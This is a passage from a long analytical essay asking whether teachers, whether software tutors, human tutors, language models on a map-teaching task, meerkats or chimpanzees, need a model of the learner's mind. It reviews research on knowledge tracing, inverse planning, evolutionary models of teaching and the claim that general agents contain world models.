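|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 36 | 33% | 27% | 65.7 |
| By knowledge estimates | 35 | 31% | 25% | 72.3 |
| By the learned policy | 42 | 4% | 60% | 72.5 |

The first two rows make an unusually clean comparison because both groups got nearly the same mixture of exercises. The higher score should therefore come from matching exercises to individual students. Students who started with low scores seemed to benefit most, averaging 69.8 with the estimates and 60.4 without, although the difference in benefit between weaker and stronger students could be due to chance.

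The third row makes the estimates look less necessary. The learned policy gave guided examples most of the time and buggy ones rarely, and its students did just as well. A fixed rule of giving mostly guided examples might therefore work about as well. Tithi and colleagues didn't test such a rule, or a cue-driven one such as giving a guided example after a mistake and a buggy one after two right answers.

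The gain is also less certain than the reported p-values of 0.005 and 0.002 suggest. The analysis used each student's score on each of six test problems. It allowed for differences in difficulty between the problems, but apparently not for good students tending to do well on all six. Accuracy alone rose only from 72.1 to 74.8 with the knowledge estimates, a difference that could be chance, so much of the improvement was in speed and shorter proofs.

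*Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (Islam, 2026) reports the other trial, in which 104 undergraduates used a probability tutor. Before most problems, students chose whether to solve the problem alone, study a worked solution, or solve it jointly with the tutor. The tutor could overrule them. It based its decisions on 130 measurements of the student's behaviour, such as the share of right answers, the time per step and the number of hints.

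Islam tested two policies for choosing the type of problem a student gets. One imitated the choices of 244 earlier students, giving more weight to those who had learned the most. The other had learned from the records of 2,716 students which choices led to the largest gains. A control group got types picked at random. Among students without a perfect score on the first test, those under the imitating policy averaged 91% on the final test, compared with 84% under the other policy and 85% under random choice.

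Detailed information about a student evidently doesn't guarantee good decisions. One of the policies did no better than chance, although it used the same 130 measurements and drew on far more data. It overruled students on 67% of their choices, nearly always in favour of a worked solution, while the imitating policy overruled them on 28%.

The success of the imitating policy is uncertain. The three groups did not differ significantly overall (p = 0.08 after adjusting for the first test), and the significant results come from one-sided comparisons between pairs of groups. Only 16 control students were left after the exclusions, so Islam added 11 from the previous year's course.

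One of the main measures was also sensitive to outliers. It divides a student's improvement by the most the student could have improved, so a student who starts near the top and then slips gets a large negative score. The averages were 0.69 for the imitating policy and 0.33 for the control group, but one control student scored −3. Without that student, the control average would be 0.46 and the gap would shrink by over a third.

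In both trials, the better policies raised test scores by about six or seven points out of 100, which is a worthwhile gain. But both trials compared these policies with random choice, so the results show the advantage of a learner model over no policy at all. A good mind-blind rule might produce part of the same gain.

### Results from simulated pupils

Two other experiments from 2026 used stronger baselines, but no real pupils. *Evaluating Adaptive Personalization of Educational Readings with Simulated Learners* (Woo, Rao and colleagues, 2026) compared fixed texts with texts that a tutor adjusted using Bayesian knowledge tracing. Simulated readers with low knowledge estimates got more explanation and examples. Each group had 50 readers per subject. In computer science, the adjusted texts raised the share of correct answers from 83.4% to 86.5%. The gain in chemistry was smaller and could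 be due to chance, and in biology the adjusted texts did very slightly worse.

Ambati and colleagues compared a tutor that always used the same strategy with one that had learned to choose among six as the conversation went on. The flexible tutor beat the best single strategy by 6.3 percentage points on the school mathematics problems, 2.6 on the simpler arithmetic and 10.1 on the multiple-choice questions. The best single strategy is hard to beat, so this is better evidence for adapting than a win over random choice would be.

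The tutor was also retrained without access to the conversation, so it had only the problem and its solution. Its success rate fell from 73% to 51% on the school mathematics problems but rose slightly, from 64% to 67%, on the multiple-choice questions. Even with simulated pupils, then, information about the pupil helped with only some of the material.

Tests on simulated pupils may overstate the benefit of a tutor that models what pupils know. Woo and colleagues gave their simulated readers a stored level of knowledge for each concept, so a tutor that estimates knowledge concept by concept is estimating something that is certain to exist. Children's knowledge may not be organised that way. Girard, Minn and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Learning of New Adaptive Instructional Policies using Logged Data*, warn that a policy can fit the simulated student too closely and then fail with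 real ones.

Girard and colleagues use records from real tutoring systems, one of them with 100,000 students, instead of simulations. They represent each student's proficiency as a single number and use the records to calculate which question difficulty would have suited each student. The resulting policies scored better than those the systems had followed. But the score goes up when students answer hard questions correctly, which isn't the same as learning, and nobody has yet used these policies to teach students.

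### What a probability leaves out

Even where a knowledge estimate helps, it contains very little information about the pupil. Of the two pupils who got du Boulay's equation wrong, one had a false belief about brackets and the other made a slip in subtraction. If the equation had been their first question, both estimates would have fallen from 0.40 to 0.22 with the parameters used above.

A designer can do better by checking each line of working and keeping separate estimates for brackets and subtraction. The first pupil's estimate for brackets then falls, the second pupil's estimate for subtraction falls, and each practises the skill they need, which will be enough for many pupils.

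But a tutor with a probability for every skill in the syllabus would still be far from having a theory of mind, because "probably hasn't mastered brackets" doesn't describe what the first pupil believes. From an estimate of 0.22, the tutor can predict only that she has about a 35% chance of getting her next question on brackets right. Someone who understood her mistake could predict that she will expand 3(10 − x) as 30 − x, and could choose an example whose answer would surprise her.

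## Finding the cases where a rule fails and reasoning about the learner succeeds

Pupils can get school algebra wrong in so many ways that it is hard to measure what a teacher gains by working out what a pupil is missing. Sevan Harootonian, Tom Griffiths, Yael Niv and Mark Ho chose a much smaller problem, in which the pupil lacks some facts about a map and the teacher may supply one of them. Their paper, *Mentalizing and heuristics as distinct cognitive strategies in human teaching*, appeared as a preprint in 2025, and the Niv Lab (2026) announced in July that *Nature Human Behaviour* had accepted it. "Mentalizing" means using theory of mind.

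### One link to reveal

The map consists of circles joined by links, and each circle is worth some points. A learner starts at the top and moves straight or diagonally down until it reaches the bottom, collecting points on the way. It can see what every circle is worth but knows only some of the links, and it takes the best path those links allow. The teacher sees all the links and the path the learner took, and reveals one link. The learner then plans again, and the teacher tries to make that second attempt score as high as possible.

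The learner is a program that plans perfectly with the links it has. The teachers don't know this, although their instructions tell them to assume that the learner took the best path it knew. They get a new learner each time and never find out whether their advice worked.

A teacher who reasons about the learner has to consider every set of links, K, that the learner might know. If V(K) is the number of points on the best path that uses only the links in K, the expected gain from revealing a link x is:

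Gain(x) = sum over all K of P(K | path) × [V(K with x added) − V(K)]

P(K | path) is the probability that the learner knows exactly the links in K, given the path it took. Any K that contains a better path has probability zero, because a learner that knew a better path would have taken it. This is *inverse planning*, working backwards from a choice to the knowledge behind it. The researchers call a teacher who always reveals the link with the largest expected gain the Bayes-optimal teacher.

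The main alternative is the *reward heuristic*, which ignores the learner and looks for big numbers:

Score(x) = points in the circle at the top of the link + points in the circle at the bottom

The rule and reasoning about the learner often lead to the same advice. In one example from the instructions, the learner takes a path worth 2 + 1 + 1 = 4. The best advice is a link from the middle circle to an endpoint worth 3, which raises the total to 6. That link also has the highest reward score on the map, so a teacher who chose by score, without thinking about the learner, would give the same advice.

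### Maps that mislead the heuristic

Suppose a map has two separate paths of three links each. The circles on the first are worth 0, 9 and 9, and those on the second are worth 7, 7 and 7. The learner takes the first path and gets 18 points, when it could have had 21 on the second.

The reward heuristic picks the link between the two nines, which scores 18. The learner has just walked along that link, so revealing it gains nothing.

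A teacher who reasons about the learner starts from the path the learner didn't take. That path has three links, so the learner might know any of eight sets of them. The learner can't know all three, or it would have taken the path. If all eight sets were equally likely beforehand, the other seven still are. Revealing one of the three links helps only if the learner already knows the other two, which is true in one of the seven cases. The learner then gains 3 points, so the expected gain is 3/7 of a point, whichever link the teacher reveals.

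The heuristic is easy to repair by adding a rule that skips the links the learner has just walked. The highest-scoring link left joins two sevens, and revealing it has the same expected gain of 3/7. The repaired heuristic handles this map perfectly, and although it responds to the learner's path, it still doesn't model the learner's mind.

On a second, more troublesome map, the learner goes through a circle worth 9 to an endpoint worth 9, again for 18 points. Another link from the same circle leads to an endpoint worth 12, for a total of 21. A separate two-link path goes through a circle worth 5 to an endpoint worth 20, for a total of 25.

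The repaired heuristic reveals the link from 5 to 20. The learner can't know both links on that path, which leaves three possibilities, and revealing this link helps in only one of them. The expected gain is 7/3, or about 2.3 points. But the learner went from the middle circle to a 9 when a 12 was available, so it can't have known the link to the 12. Revealing that link always gains 3 points.

One could add another rule that reveals a better turning off the path just walked, if there was one. This works until someone raises the value of the 20-point endpoint to 25. The separate path would then gain 12 points and the link from 5 to 25 would gain an expected 4, so the new rule would give the wrong advice.

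To get both versions right, a rule has to divide the extra points on the separate path by three before comparing them with the gain from the turning. Three is the number of sets of links that fit what the learner did. For a separate path of k links, that number is 2ᵏ − 1, which is why the first map gave seven. Applying the rule now amounts to making the inference, although the learner no longer appears in it.

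In principle, somebody could work out the best advice for every map in advance and put it in a list, because the Bayes-optimal choice depends only on the links, the points and the path, all of which the teacher can see. The map in the instructions has 17 links and 17 possible paths. If each of the nine circles below the start is worth 0, 1, 2 or 3 points, the list would need about 4.5 million entries for that one arrangement of links. Reasoning about the learner gives the same advice from a single formula, and it also works on maps that nobody has listed.

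The limit of one link also matters, because a teacher free to reveal all 17 could show the whole map without thinking about the learner. *Utility-based Adaptive Teaching Strategies using Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2023) builds a similar constraint into its task. A machine teacher has to show a learner where to find the objects it needs, without knowing the learner's goal or how well it can sense its surroundings. The teacher infers both from a path the learner took in a simpler setting, then picks the demonstration that is informative enough for the least effort. If demonstrations took no effort, the teacher could always choose the most complete one, so inference is most useful when the teacher can't show everything.

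### What people do

The Princeton researchers asked people to teach on 20 of these maps and their mirror images, then compared each person's choices with several models of teaching. Each model gives every link a value U, and the probability that a teacher picks the link is proportional to exp(βU). When β is large, the teacher nearly always picks the link the model favours, and when β is zero, the teacher picks at random. The comparison penalises models with more adjustable parameters, since these can fit almost any data.

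Some people's choices fitted the teacher who reasons about the learner, while other people's fitted simpler heuristics. Their average scores formed two clusters, with the first group mostly in the higher one. *Modeling Cognitive Strategies in Teaching* (Harootonian, Niv and colleagues, 2024), an earlier conference abstract on the same task, also reported that the most effective teachers took the learner's knowledge into account.

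This link between reasoning and high scores is partly built into the scoring. A choice's *teaching score* is its expected gain, by the formula above, divided by the largest expected gain available on that map, so anyone who chooses as the Bayes-optimal teacher does scores 1 by definition. The score can also make small differences look large. On the first map above, the heuristic scores 0 and the best choice scores 1, but the best choice leaves the learner better off only one time in seven.

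Experiments 2 and 3, both preregistered, examined what makes people use one strategy or the other. Experiment 2 found that people adapt their strategy to the maps they face. In Experiment 3, some people first practiced on maps where the reward heuristic led to good advice, and others practiced on maps where it led to bad advice. Everyone then got test maps where it led to bad advice. Like the recorded calls in the meerkat experiment, the test maps put a simple cue in conflict with what the learner needs.

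People who practised on the friendly maps relied more on the heuristic and did worse on the test, even though nobody in either group learned how their advice turned out. It isn't obvious how people on the misleading maps noticed that the heuristic was bad. They may have seen that the biggest numbers were often on links the learner had already used.

During practice in the third experiment, some participants first marked three links that the learner might not know, then gave advice. This improved their teaching, and the improvement lasted into the test, when they no longer had to mark anything. Others marked three links attached to the most valuable circles, which pushed them towards the heuristic. With either kind of marking, it no longer mattered which maps people had practised on.

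So people who can reason about a learner often don't. The researchers attribute this to the effort such reasoning takes, which people avoid when a simple rule seems good enough. This fits the third experiment, where prompting people to do part of the work was enough to improve their teaching.

All of this evidence comes from people's choices, which a sufficiently elaborate rule could reproduce, but brain scans provide a different kind of evidence. In *Teachers recruit mentalizing regions to represent learners’ beliefs*, Vélez, Chen and colleagues scanned 28 people while they chose examples to help learners answer abstract multiple-choice questions. Brain areas associated with thinking about other minds represented what the learners believed, so the human teachers seem to have been tracking beliefs, at least in that task.

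### Language models on the same maps

*Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?* (Harootonian, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 language models on a text version of the task. Seven came from OpenAI: GPT-5, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-3.5, o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini. The others were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next. Each run through the 40 maps counted as one simulated teacher, and most models did 30 to 40 runs.

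Most of the models scored well, and the Bayes-optimal teacher best described most models' choices. Heuristics described the models' choices much less often than people's. The exceptions were o3-mini, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, whose runs were more mixed, like people's. Most models also tended to do worse on the same maps as people. For seven of them, scores on the 20 maps had a correlation of 0.76 to 0.89 with people's scores. GPT-3.5 and Llama 4 Maverick showed no significant correlation.

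The number of runs makes this evidence look stronger than it is, because thirty runs of one model are close to copies of each other, unlike thirty people. For eight of the models, the researchers had also turned off most of the randomness in the output, so the main difference between runs was the order of the maps.

The marking step affected the models differently than it affected people. The models marked sensible links when asked, but marking links the learner might not know did not reliably improve their advice. Some models did worse afterwards, especially if they had been marking the links attached to valuable circles. One possible reason is that the models weren't avoiding effort, so the extra step had no such problem to correct. Another is that a model can list what a learner doesn't know without using the list to decide what to teach.

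Harootonian and colleagues caution that a model "best described" as inferring what the learner knows might only be imitating that inference. It might have learned an elaborate mapping from paths and points to good advice, without representing the learner's knowledge. Such a mapping would be a compressed version of the 4.5-million-entry list. They suggest testing the models on maps designed to defeat such shortcuts, and with learners that don't choose in the usual way.

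The second of these tests seems more promising. Suppose the instructions said that the learner always takes the leftmost link it knows, whatever the points. On the second map above, if the endpoint worth 12 is to the right of the one the learner chose, the choice no longer shows that the learner doesn't know the link to the 12. A teacher who reasons about the learner should then be less confident in revealing that link, while a teacher with a fixed mapping should be as confident as before.

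The 12 models are all old by late-2026 standards, and newer ones may well do better. But a high score on these maps wouldn't make a model a good tutor. *AI Assistants Overassist* (Teo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with human teachers on debugging code, mathematics and brain teasers. The models stepped in earlier and more often, and tended to give whole solutions where people gave hints. In the map task, the teacher's only goal is to raise the learner's score on the next attempt, so giving away the solution works very well, even though it prepares the learner poorly for later problems.

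### Human tutors and their scripts

If people save effort on a small map, one would expect them to save even more over an hour of tutoring. They do, according to *What Do Human Tutors Do?*, VanLehn's review of research on adults who tutor one student at a time.

Tutors who choose the tasks themselves mostly work through a *curriculum script*, a list that runs from easy to hard, and use their impression of the student to decide how fast to go. In a 1987 study by Putnam, tutors typically moved on to the next type of problem after two or three right answers. Although these tutors had a theory of mind, they followed almost exactly the mastery rule in ASSISTments.

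Tutors can usually tell which correct ideas a student hasn't mastered yet, but they rarely seem to know what the student believes instead, and they rarely ask questions that would reveal it. The research VanLehn cites for this includes Putnam's study and a later one by Chi, Siler and Jeong (2004). When researchers gave tutors details of their students' misconceptions, the tutors typically carried on as before, but giving them a list of the correct ideas the students were missing made their tutoring more effective.

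If a tutor builds up a picture of the student's mind, getting to know the student should help. Siler and VanLehn found that tutors who stayed with the same student for an extended period were no more effective than tutors who rotated between students.

Tutors often check on students by asking, "Do you understand?" The students who most need help give the least reliable answers. In one study of students working through examples, those who learned the most expressed doubt in 45% of their comments on their own understanding, compared with 15% for those who learned the least. Other research found the same pattern in answers to tutors' questions. A tutor who moves on whenever a student says "yes" will therefore tend to leave the weakest students behind.

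This puts most human tutoring around the knowledge estimate in the four grades of teacher set out at the start, with a script to set the order. VanLehn similarly compares human tutors to tutoring software that records only which correct ideas a student has. Human tutors also raise scores only slightly more than software that checks each step.

One exception is a study in which tutors directly pointed out errors that were clearly slips, such as typing mistakes. If an error might have come from a misunderstanding, they were more likely to give hints so that the student could find it. Choosing between these responses requires judging why the student went wrong, which a streak counter can't do. In other studies, tutors who taught the causes of heavy rainfall uncovered students' false beliefs and argued them away, and tutors who helped students with an invention task used more sophisticated methods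 than usual. As VanLehn says, the research is about how often tutors do such things, not whether they can.

The similarity between human tutors and simple software may be due as much to the homework as to the teaching. The tasks come in a sensible order and most students lack the same knowledge, so a tutor has little need for a theory of mind. In people, as Lomas and colleagues say of other animals, different mechanisms can serve the same teaching function.

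### When the teacher has the wrong learner in mind

On the maps, teachers had to work out what the learner knew, but the instructions told them how the learner made its choices. Teachers outside the laboratory have to judge that for themselves, and they can get it badly wrong. In *When teaching breaks down*, adults failed to teach a simple task to people who were new to it, yet were highly confident that they had succeeded. Their examples were good for the learners they had in mind, but didn't rule out other possibilities that the real learners were considering and the teachers hadn't thought of.

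The number of examples a teacher must give can depend heavily on how the pupil learns. Suppose the numbers from 1 to 37 are "low" and those from 38 to 100 are "high". If the teacher knows that the pupil looks for a cut-off, two examples are enough: 37 is low and 38 is high. A pupil who memorises each number separately needs all 100.

In 2019 Sanjoy Dasgupta, Daniel Hsu and colleagues proved in *Teaching a black-box learner* that a teacher who knows nothing about how the learner generalises, and cannot interact with it, can do no better than giving random examples. With the 100 numbers, the cut-off is certain only once both 37 and 38 have come up, which takes 67 random examples on average.

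A teacher that interacts with the learner can find a set of examples provably not much larger than the smallest possible one, without being told what kind of learner it is teaching. It does this by seeing what the learner currently gets wrong and picking new examples from among those errors.

A very simple version of this works for the 100 numbers. The tutor asks about numbers at random and gives the right answer whenever the pupil is wrong or doesn't know. A pupil with a cut-off gives wrong answers only for numbers between that cut-off and the true one. A correction at a random place in this range removes about half of it on average, even if the pupil moves the cut-off only far enough to fit the correction.

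| What the teacher does | Pupil who thinks in cut-offs | Pupil who memorises |
|---|---|---|
| Shows 37 and 38 | Needs 2 examples | Still doesn't know the other 98 |
| Shows random examples and asks nothing | Needs about 67 on average | Needs 100 |
| Asks at random and corrects wrong answers | Needs at most about 9 corrections on average | Needs 100 corrections |

The rule in the last row is mind-blind because the tutor corrects each wrong answer without determining which pupil it has. Yet one pupil gets about nine corrections and the other gets 100, which is about what each needs. Knowing in advance that the pupil thinks in cut-offs would save only about seven of the nine.

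It would save many more questions, though. When the pupil is wrong about only one number, a tutor that goes through the numbers in random order needs about 50 questions to find it. Dasgupta and colleagues let their teacher see all the learner's current answers at once, which is reasonable if the learner is a program but not if it is a child. *Ask or Tell* treats it as normal for human teachers to be uncertain about what a student knows and to have to balance questions against instructions. In two experiments, people faced this choice while teaching a student to build a tower of coloured blocks.

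A teacher can also use the learner's responses to find out how it learns. *Iterative Machine Teaching for Black-box Markov Learners* describes the learner as a system that moves between states according to unknown parameters, so the teacher has to find the best policy for that system. This goes further than correcting errors because the teacher has a model of how the learner changes, though the model needn't contain anything we would recognise as a belief.

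The calculation for the 100 numbers also assumes that the pupil never forgets a correction and always revises the cut-off to fit, but children don't always do so. The pupil with the false belief about brackets may accept that 3(10 − x) is 30 − 3x because the tutor has just said so, and then expand the next bracket in her old way.

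## Asking where the knowledge of the learner came from

A tutoring program could have an explanation ready for that pupil only if a designer had worked out in advance what the pupil believes about brackets. The program would then be delivering the results of the designer's theory of mind. A critic could make the same objection to every example so far. Teaching policies that don't represent the learner's mind suit learners because something fitted them to learners, so perhaps the learner model exists outside the teacher.

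The fit between the teaching and the pupil can come from natural selection, the tutoring system's designer or the pupil's own ability to learn, and of these only the designer can draw on a theory of mind.

### Rules that suited past pupils

The meerkat helper's rule about begging calls presumably spread because pups did well under it. Because Hoppitt and colleagues treat teaching as a form of altruism, they apply Hamilton's rule, the standard condition for altruism towards relatives to evolve:

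c < br

Here c is the reproductive success the teacher loses by teaching, b is the reproductive success the pupil gains, and r is how closely the two are related. Full siblings have an r of ½, so for selection to favour teaching between them, the pupil must gain more than twice what the teacher loses.

The pupil's benefit is only what the lesson adds to what the pupil would have learned anyway. The teacher's loss is what it gives up minus anything it gets back. Meerkat helpers have to feed pups for weeks, so a pup that learns to hunt sooner saves them food. This could explain why immigrant males sometimes teach pups they aren't related to.

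Fogarty, Strimling and Laland (2011), in *The Evolution of Teaching*, built a mathematical model of when teaching should spread. Each animal may learn a skill alone, with probability A, or from an older role model. If the role model has the skill, the animal picks it up with probability S by watching, or T if the role model teaches. An animal without the skill has a fitness of 1, and the skill raises this to w. Teachers who have the skill keep only a fraction m of their fitness, because lessons take time, and all teachers pay a fixed cost k for the brain that teaching needs. If a share i of the population already has the skill, a rare teaching gene spreads when:

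r × i × (T − S) × (mw − 1) > w(1 − m)(A + iS) + k

The left side is the gain to teachers, who are more likely to have been taught themselves because their role model is often a relative with the same gene. The right side combines what they lose through lessons with the fixed loss. The table applies the formula to three skills, with r = 0.5, T = 0.9, w = 1.75, m = 0.915 and k = 0.01.

| Skill | A and S | Share who have it | Gain | Loss | Does teaching spread? |
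|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0.01 each | 2% | 0.005 | 0.012 | No |
| Middling | 0.20 each | 41% | 0.086 | 0.052 | Yes |
| Easy | 0.45 each | 92% | 0.124 | 0.138 | No |

Teaching an easy skill is wasteful because most pupils would learn it anyway, while few animals have a hard skill to pass on. Fogarty and colleagues think the narrow range between these extremes explains why animal teaching is rare and specific. Meerkats, for example, teach pups to handle prey but not what to eat.

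In *Human Teaching and Cumulative Cultural Evolution*, Caldwell, Renner and Atkinson (2017) asked people to tie knots. Access to an experienced partner helped more than seeing only the finished knot or the stages of tying it, but only for the most complex knots. The result for simpler knots fits the easy end of the table.

At the hard end, the result depends on the fixed cost, k. Without it, the loss in the first row falls to about 0.002, and teaching spreads. A rule triggered by a call that helpers can already hear should need very little extra brain. Selection could therefore favour mind-blind teaching where it wouldn't favour teaching that required a theory of mind and much more brain to support it.

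The species that teach fit this account reasonably well. Ants, bees, babblers and meerkats, which make up most of the best cases, are cooperative breeders that share the work of raising young. Sharing reduces the burden on each teacher, and group members are often close relatives. Cats raise their kittens alone, but kittens have few other chances to practise hunting. However, the account covers only a handful of species, and biologists knew about most of them before proposing it.

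### Apes that may track what others know

Chimpanzees are a useful test because they are among the animals most likely to have some theory of mind. *Do chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) attribute preferences to virtual competitors?* describes an experiment by Hare and colleagues in which a subordinate and a dominant chimpanzee entered a room from different sides. Both could see one piece of food, but a screen hid another piece from the dominant. The subordinates went for the hidden piece. According to *Chimpanzees attribute agency to virtual animals, but not to self-propelled shapes*, chimpanzees also distinguish a partner who won't do something from one who can't.

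The difficulty is the same as with the meerkats. *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers* points out that such tests usually can't distinguish an animal that attributes knowledge to others from one that follows rules about where others' eyes and bodies are pointing.

The evidence from bonobos is also disputed. Townrow and Krupenye (2025) tested only three animals for *Bonobos point more for ignorant than knowledgeable social partners*, whose title states the result. Catherine Crockford, who studies ape communication, told Michigan Public (2025) that at least two of the three showed the effect. *Communicative mentalization is limited in nonhuman great apes*, a reply based on much larger samples, suggests that only humans may communicate based on what others know.

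Even if chimpanzees do track what others know, they don't teach much. Hoppitt and colleagues suggest that teaching would bring little benefit, because young chimpanzees feed beside their mothers for years and are very good at learning from others (a high S in the model).

Later evidence of teaching qualifies this picture but also fits the explanation. *Teaching varies with task complexity in wild chimpanzees* (Musgrave, Lonsdorf and colleagues, 2020) compares how two populations share tools for catching termites. At Gombe in Tanzania, chimpanzees use one kind of tool, which they can make from many materials. At Goualougo in the Republic of Congo, they use several kinds in sequence and make them from particular plants. Tools changed hands three times as often at Goualougo, according to *Chimpanzees more likely to share tools, teach skills when task is complex* (Washington University in St.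 Louis). Mothers there usually responded to a request by actively handing over the tool. Gombe mothers never did this, and usually refused.

The young made comparable requests in both places, so "give when asked" can't be the mothers' whole rule. The mothers may understand that a Goualougo infant can't yet make a good probe. They may also have learned, or evolved, different habits in places where the benefits of sharing differ. *Tool transfers are a form of teaching among chimpanzees* gives some reason to suspect foresight, at least about tools, because Goualougo mothers sometimes brought a spare probe or split one lengthwise and kept half. But the recipient initiated all 96 transfers in that study, so a request may still trigger the lesson.

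In the newest study, *Savanna chimpanzee tool and fruit transfers facilitate the transmission of technological behaviours* (2026), Sánchez-Megías, Barciela and colleagues recorded 33 tool transfers at Dindefelo in Senegal and concluded that tool transfer there is a type of teaching. That label seems too generous for many of the 33. In 14 cases the recipient picked up a tool that another chimpanzee had just abandoned, and ten recipients were adults. The owner offered a tool unprompted only once.

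Chimpanzees seem to teach sometimes, mostly when their young would otherwise struggle. If they have theory of mind, it is evidently not enough to make teaching common. The benefit of teaching is a better predictor than intelligence of which animals teach.

### What the designer puts in

The critic's point is partly right for software. Whoever writes a message for a particular wrong answer has to reason about what the pupil was thinking, and the message helps only if that reasoning is correct.

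Designers also improve tutors without reasoning about pupils, by testing them and discarding what fails, much as natural selection does. When the ASSISTments team compared text hints with video, they could keep whichever raised scores without knowing why it worked. Skinner's writers could tell from pupils' errors that a frame was bad, though they probably had to think about pupils to write a better one.

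Animals are better counterexamples than software to the claim that all teaching requires a theory of mind. Someone could weaken that claim to say that a theory of mind must have been involved somewhere in the history of every teaching policy. Software is not a counterexample to the weaker claim, because people designed it, but meerkats are if their rule evolved, as it seems to have done. Natural selection can favor a rule because pups fare better under it than under others, without any understanding of what a pup knows.

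### What the pupil brings

A teacher can also succeed with a simple rule because the pupil does most of the learning on its own. A meerkat pup works out how to subdue a scorpion by trying, and a babbler nestling learns what a purr means by ordinary conditioning. Hoppitt and colleagues argue that teaching evolves by exploiting ways of learning that already exist. Chicks already peck where they see another bird pecking, so a hen only has to exaggerate her pecks. By the same logic, the researchers don't expect meerkats to teach by demonstration, because nobody has found imitation in carnivores.

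*Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference* (Keßler, Bautista-Salinero and colleagues, 2026) used a simulation to test how much a learner can get from an expert when neither infers what the other knows. The learner searched for rewards on a ten-by-ten grid with walls. For ten rounds it could watch an expert that had already practised there for 120 rounds, and for the next ten it was alone.

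Some learners tended to move towards the expert. Others gave extra value to each move they saw the expert make. Within each group, some built a map of where each move leads and used it to rehearse, while others only learned which moves had worked.

While the expert was there, all these learners did better than the best solitary ones. Once it left, the performance of followers without a map fell sharply, below that of similar learners that had never had an expert. Followers with a map kept their advantage, and their maps ended up closer to the expert's than solitary learners' maps did. Following the expert had taken them to useful parts of the grid, and they had built their maps through their own learning.

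Learners that valued the expert's moves did about as well without a map, at least until the rewards changed places. The expert also wasn't teaching, since it was only acting for its own ends. Even so, the simulation shows how a pupil can acquire a rich model of a task from someone who has no model of the pupil. The pupil's map is of the grid, so the critic can't point to this part of the fit as a hidden model of the learner.

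### Whether a fixed rule contains a model

The critic might still say that a rule that fits learners well must contain a model of them, whatever produced the rule. The critic could cite the good regulator theorem of 1970, which people often take to show that anything that controls a system well must be a model of that system. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) explain in *General agents contain world models* that the theorem proves much less. Under strong assumptions, it shows that a good controller always responds to the same state in the same way, which is also true of a tutor that responds to everything with "next question".

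Richens and colleagues prove a more demanding theorem, which applies to an agent under these conditions:

- The environment has a finite number of states. The agent can see which one it is in, and can get from any state to any other.
- The probability that an action leads from one state to another doesn't change over time.
- The agent accepts goals, including sequences of up to n steps and choices between such sequences.
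- For every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

Anyone who can give this agent goals and watch what it does can then estimate each probability P, with an error of at most:

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.24 for goals of 11 steps and 0.07 for goals of 101.

The method is to offer the tutor bets. Suppose an exercise has some chance P of getting a pupil from one state to another. The tutor is asked to bring about either "the exercise works more than k times in n tries" or "it works k times or fewer", with a different opening move for each. A capable tutor opens with the move for the likelier outcome. If k is raised from zero until the tutor switches moves, k/n at that point is roughly P. This means P can be inferred from the tutor's choices even if the tutor doesn't store it explicitly.

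The proof does not apply to a narrow rule, because nobody can offer it these bets. An ant leading a nest-mate has one destination, and a streak counter does the same thing whatever the pupil is meant to learn. Richens and colleagues also prove that agents whose goals concern only the immediate result of their next action need no such model. The probabilities cannot be inferred even from a perfect policy of that kind.

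A tutor that could teach any of a hundred topics, in any order and over a long course, would be much closer to the agent in the theorem. Even if it taught imperfectly, it might still be possible to recover a model from it. In a test with 20 states and 5 actions, the researchers recovered a good model even from agents that failed completely at some goals.

Pupils fit the other conditions less well. A pupil who learns something for good can't return to ignorance, so some states can't be reached from others. The tutor also sees only the pupil's answers, not the pupil's state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes the requirement that the agent sees the state, and also covers agents that act partly at random. But the goals must still refer to the real state, such as whether the pupil understands brackets. If they refer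 only to what the tutor observes, such as right answers, a perfect tutor may not need to know the underlying probabilities. How much it would need to know is an open question.

Even where the theorem applies, it shows less than the critic needs. It yields probabilities of moving between states, but someone has to define the states. If they are "has the skill" and "lacks it", the result is close to the learning rate in knowledge tracing, which doesn't describe beliefs. Richens and colleagues also stress that the model is encoded in the policy, which doesn't show that the agent uses it to plan. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that "world model" is now used so loosely that it can cover almost any policy. The theorem therefore gives moderate support to the flexible-teaching reading and none to the all-teaching reading.

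### Leaving the model out of the running system

The designer of a tutor could use Bayesian knowledge tracing to simulate pupils, find that three right answers in a row are enough, and put only the number three in the program. Other people can check the simulation for mistakes before any pupil uses the tutor. The running tutor contains this result but can't use the learner model to work out anything new, and nobody could tell from the number three what a pupil believes about brackets.

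This matters for the inseparability claim, which is about what a system can do. The designer could manipulate pupils, but could already do so before writing the program.

The reply only works for rules that people can read. The list of 4.5 million best answers for the map task would also contain only results, but nobody could check it line by line. A neural network trained on pupils' scores is even harder to check, because it may have formed its own learner model during training, and leaving out the designers' model wouldn't remove it.

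A teacher that follows a rule without a model of the learner can't detect when the rule has stopped fitting. Helpers in the playback experiment gave live prey to pups too young for it. Caldwell and colleagues argue more generally that teaching shaped by selection suits skills a species has needed for a very long time, and is unlikely to extend to a new invention.

Software has the same weakness. Suppose a school switches from typed answers to multiple choice with four options, which raises the chance of a lucky guess from one in ten to one in four. If pupils pass by getting three answers in a row right, the share of guessers who pass within 20 questions rises from about 2% to 20%. Requiring a longer streak would stop most of them, but nothing in the program prompts that change. A knowledge estimate with a fixed guessing rate would also overestimate what pupils know. Somebody has to notice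 that pupils are passing without learning, work out why, and change the rule.

A tutor that made such repairs itself would need to know more about its pupils. Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with a changed environment takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same one. Otherwise the designer has to keep coming back to make the repairs, and how often depends on the subject. A good set of rules for teaching fractions could last for years, because fractions haven't changed since Skinner's day, but a course on software that changes every month would need its designer almost all the time.

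## Checking whether a mind-blind policy can manipulate

Natural selection can produce behavioral rules for exploiting victims as well as for teaching pupils, and an animal can follow either kind without understanding the other animal's mind. If an animal can manipulate others just by following such a rule, leaving theory of mind out of a tutoring system is not enough to make it safe.

Every combination has at least one good example:

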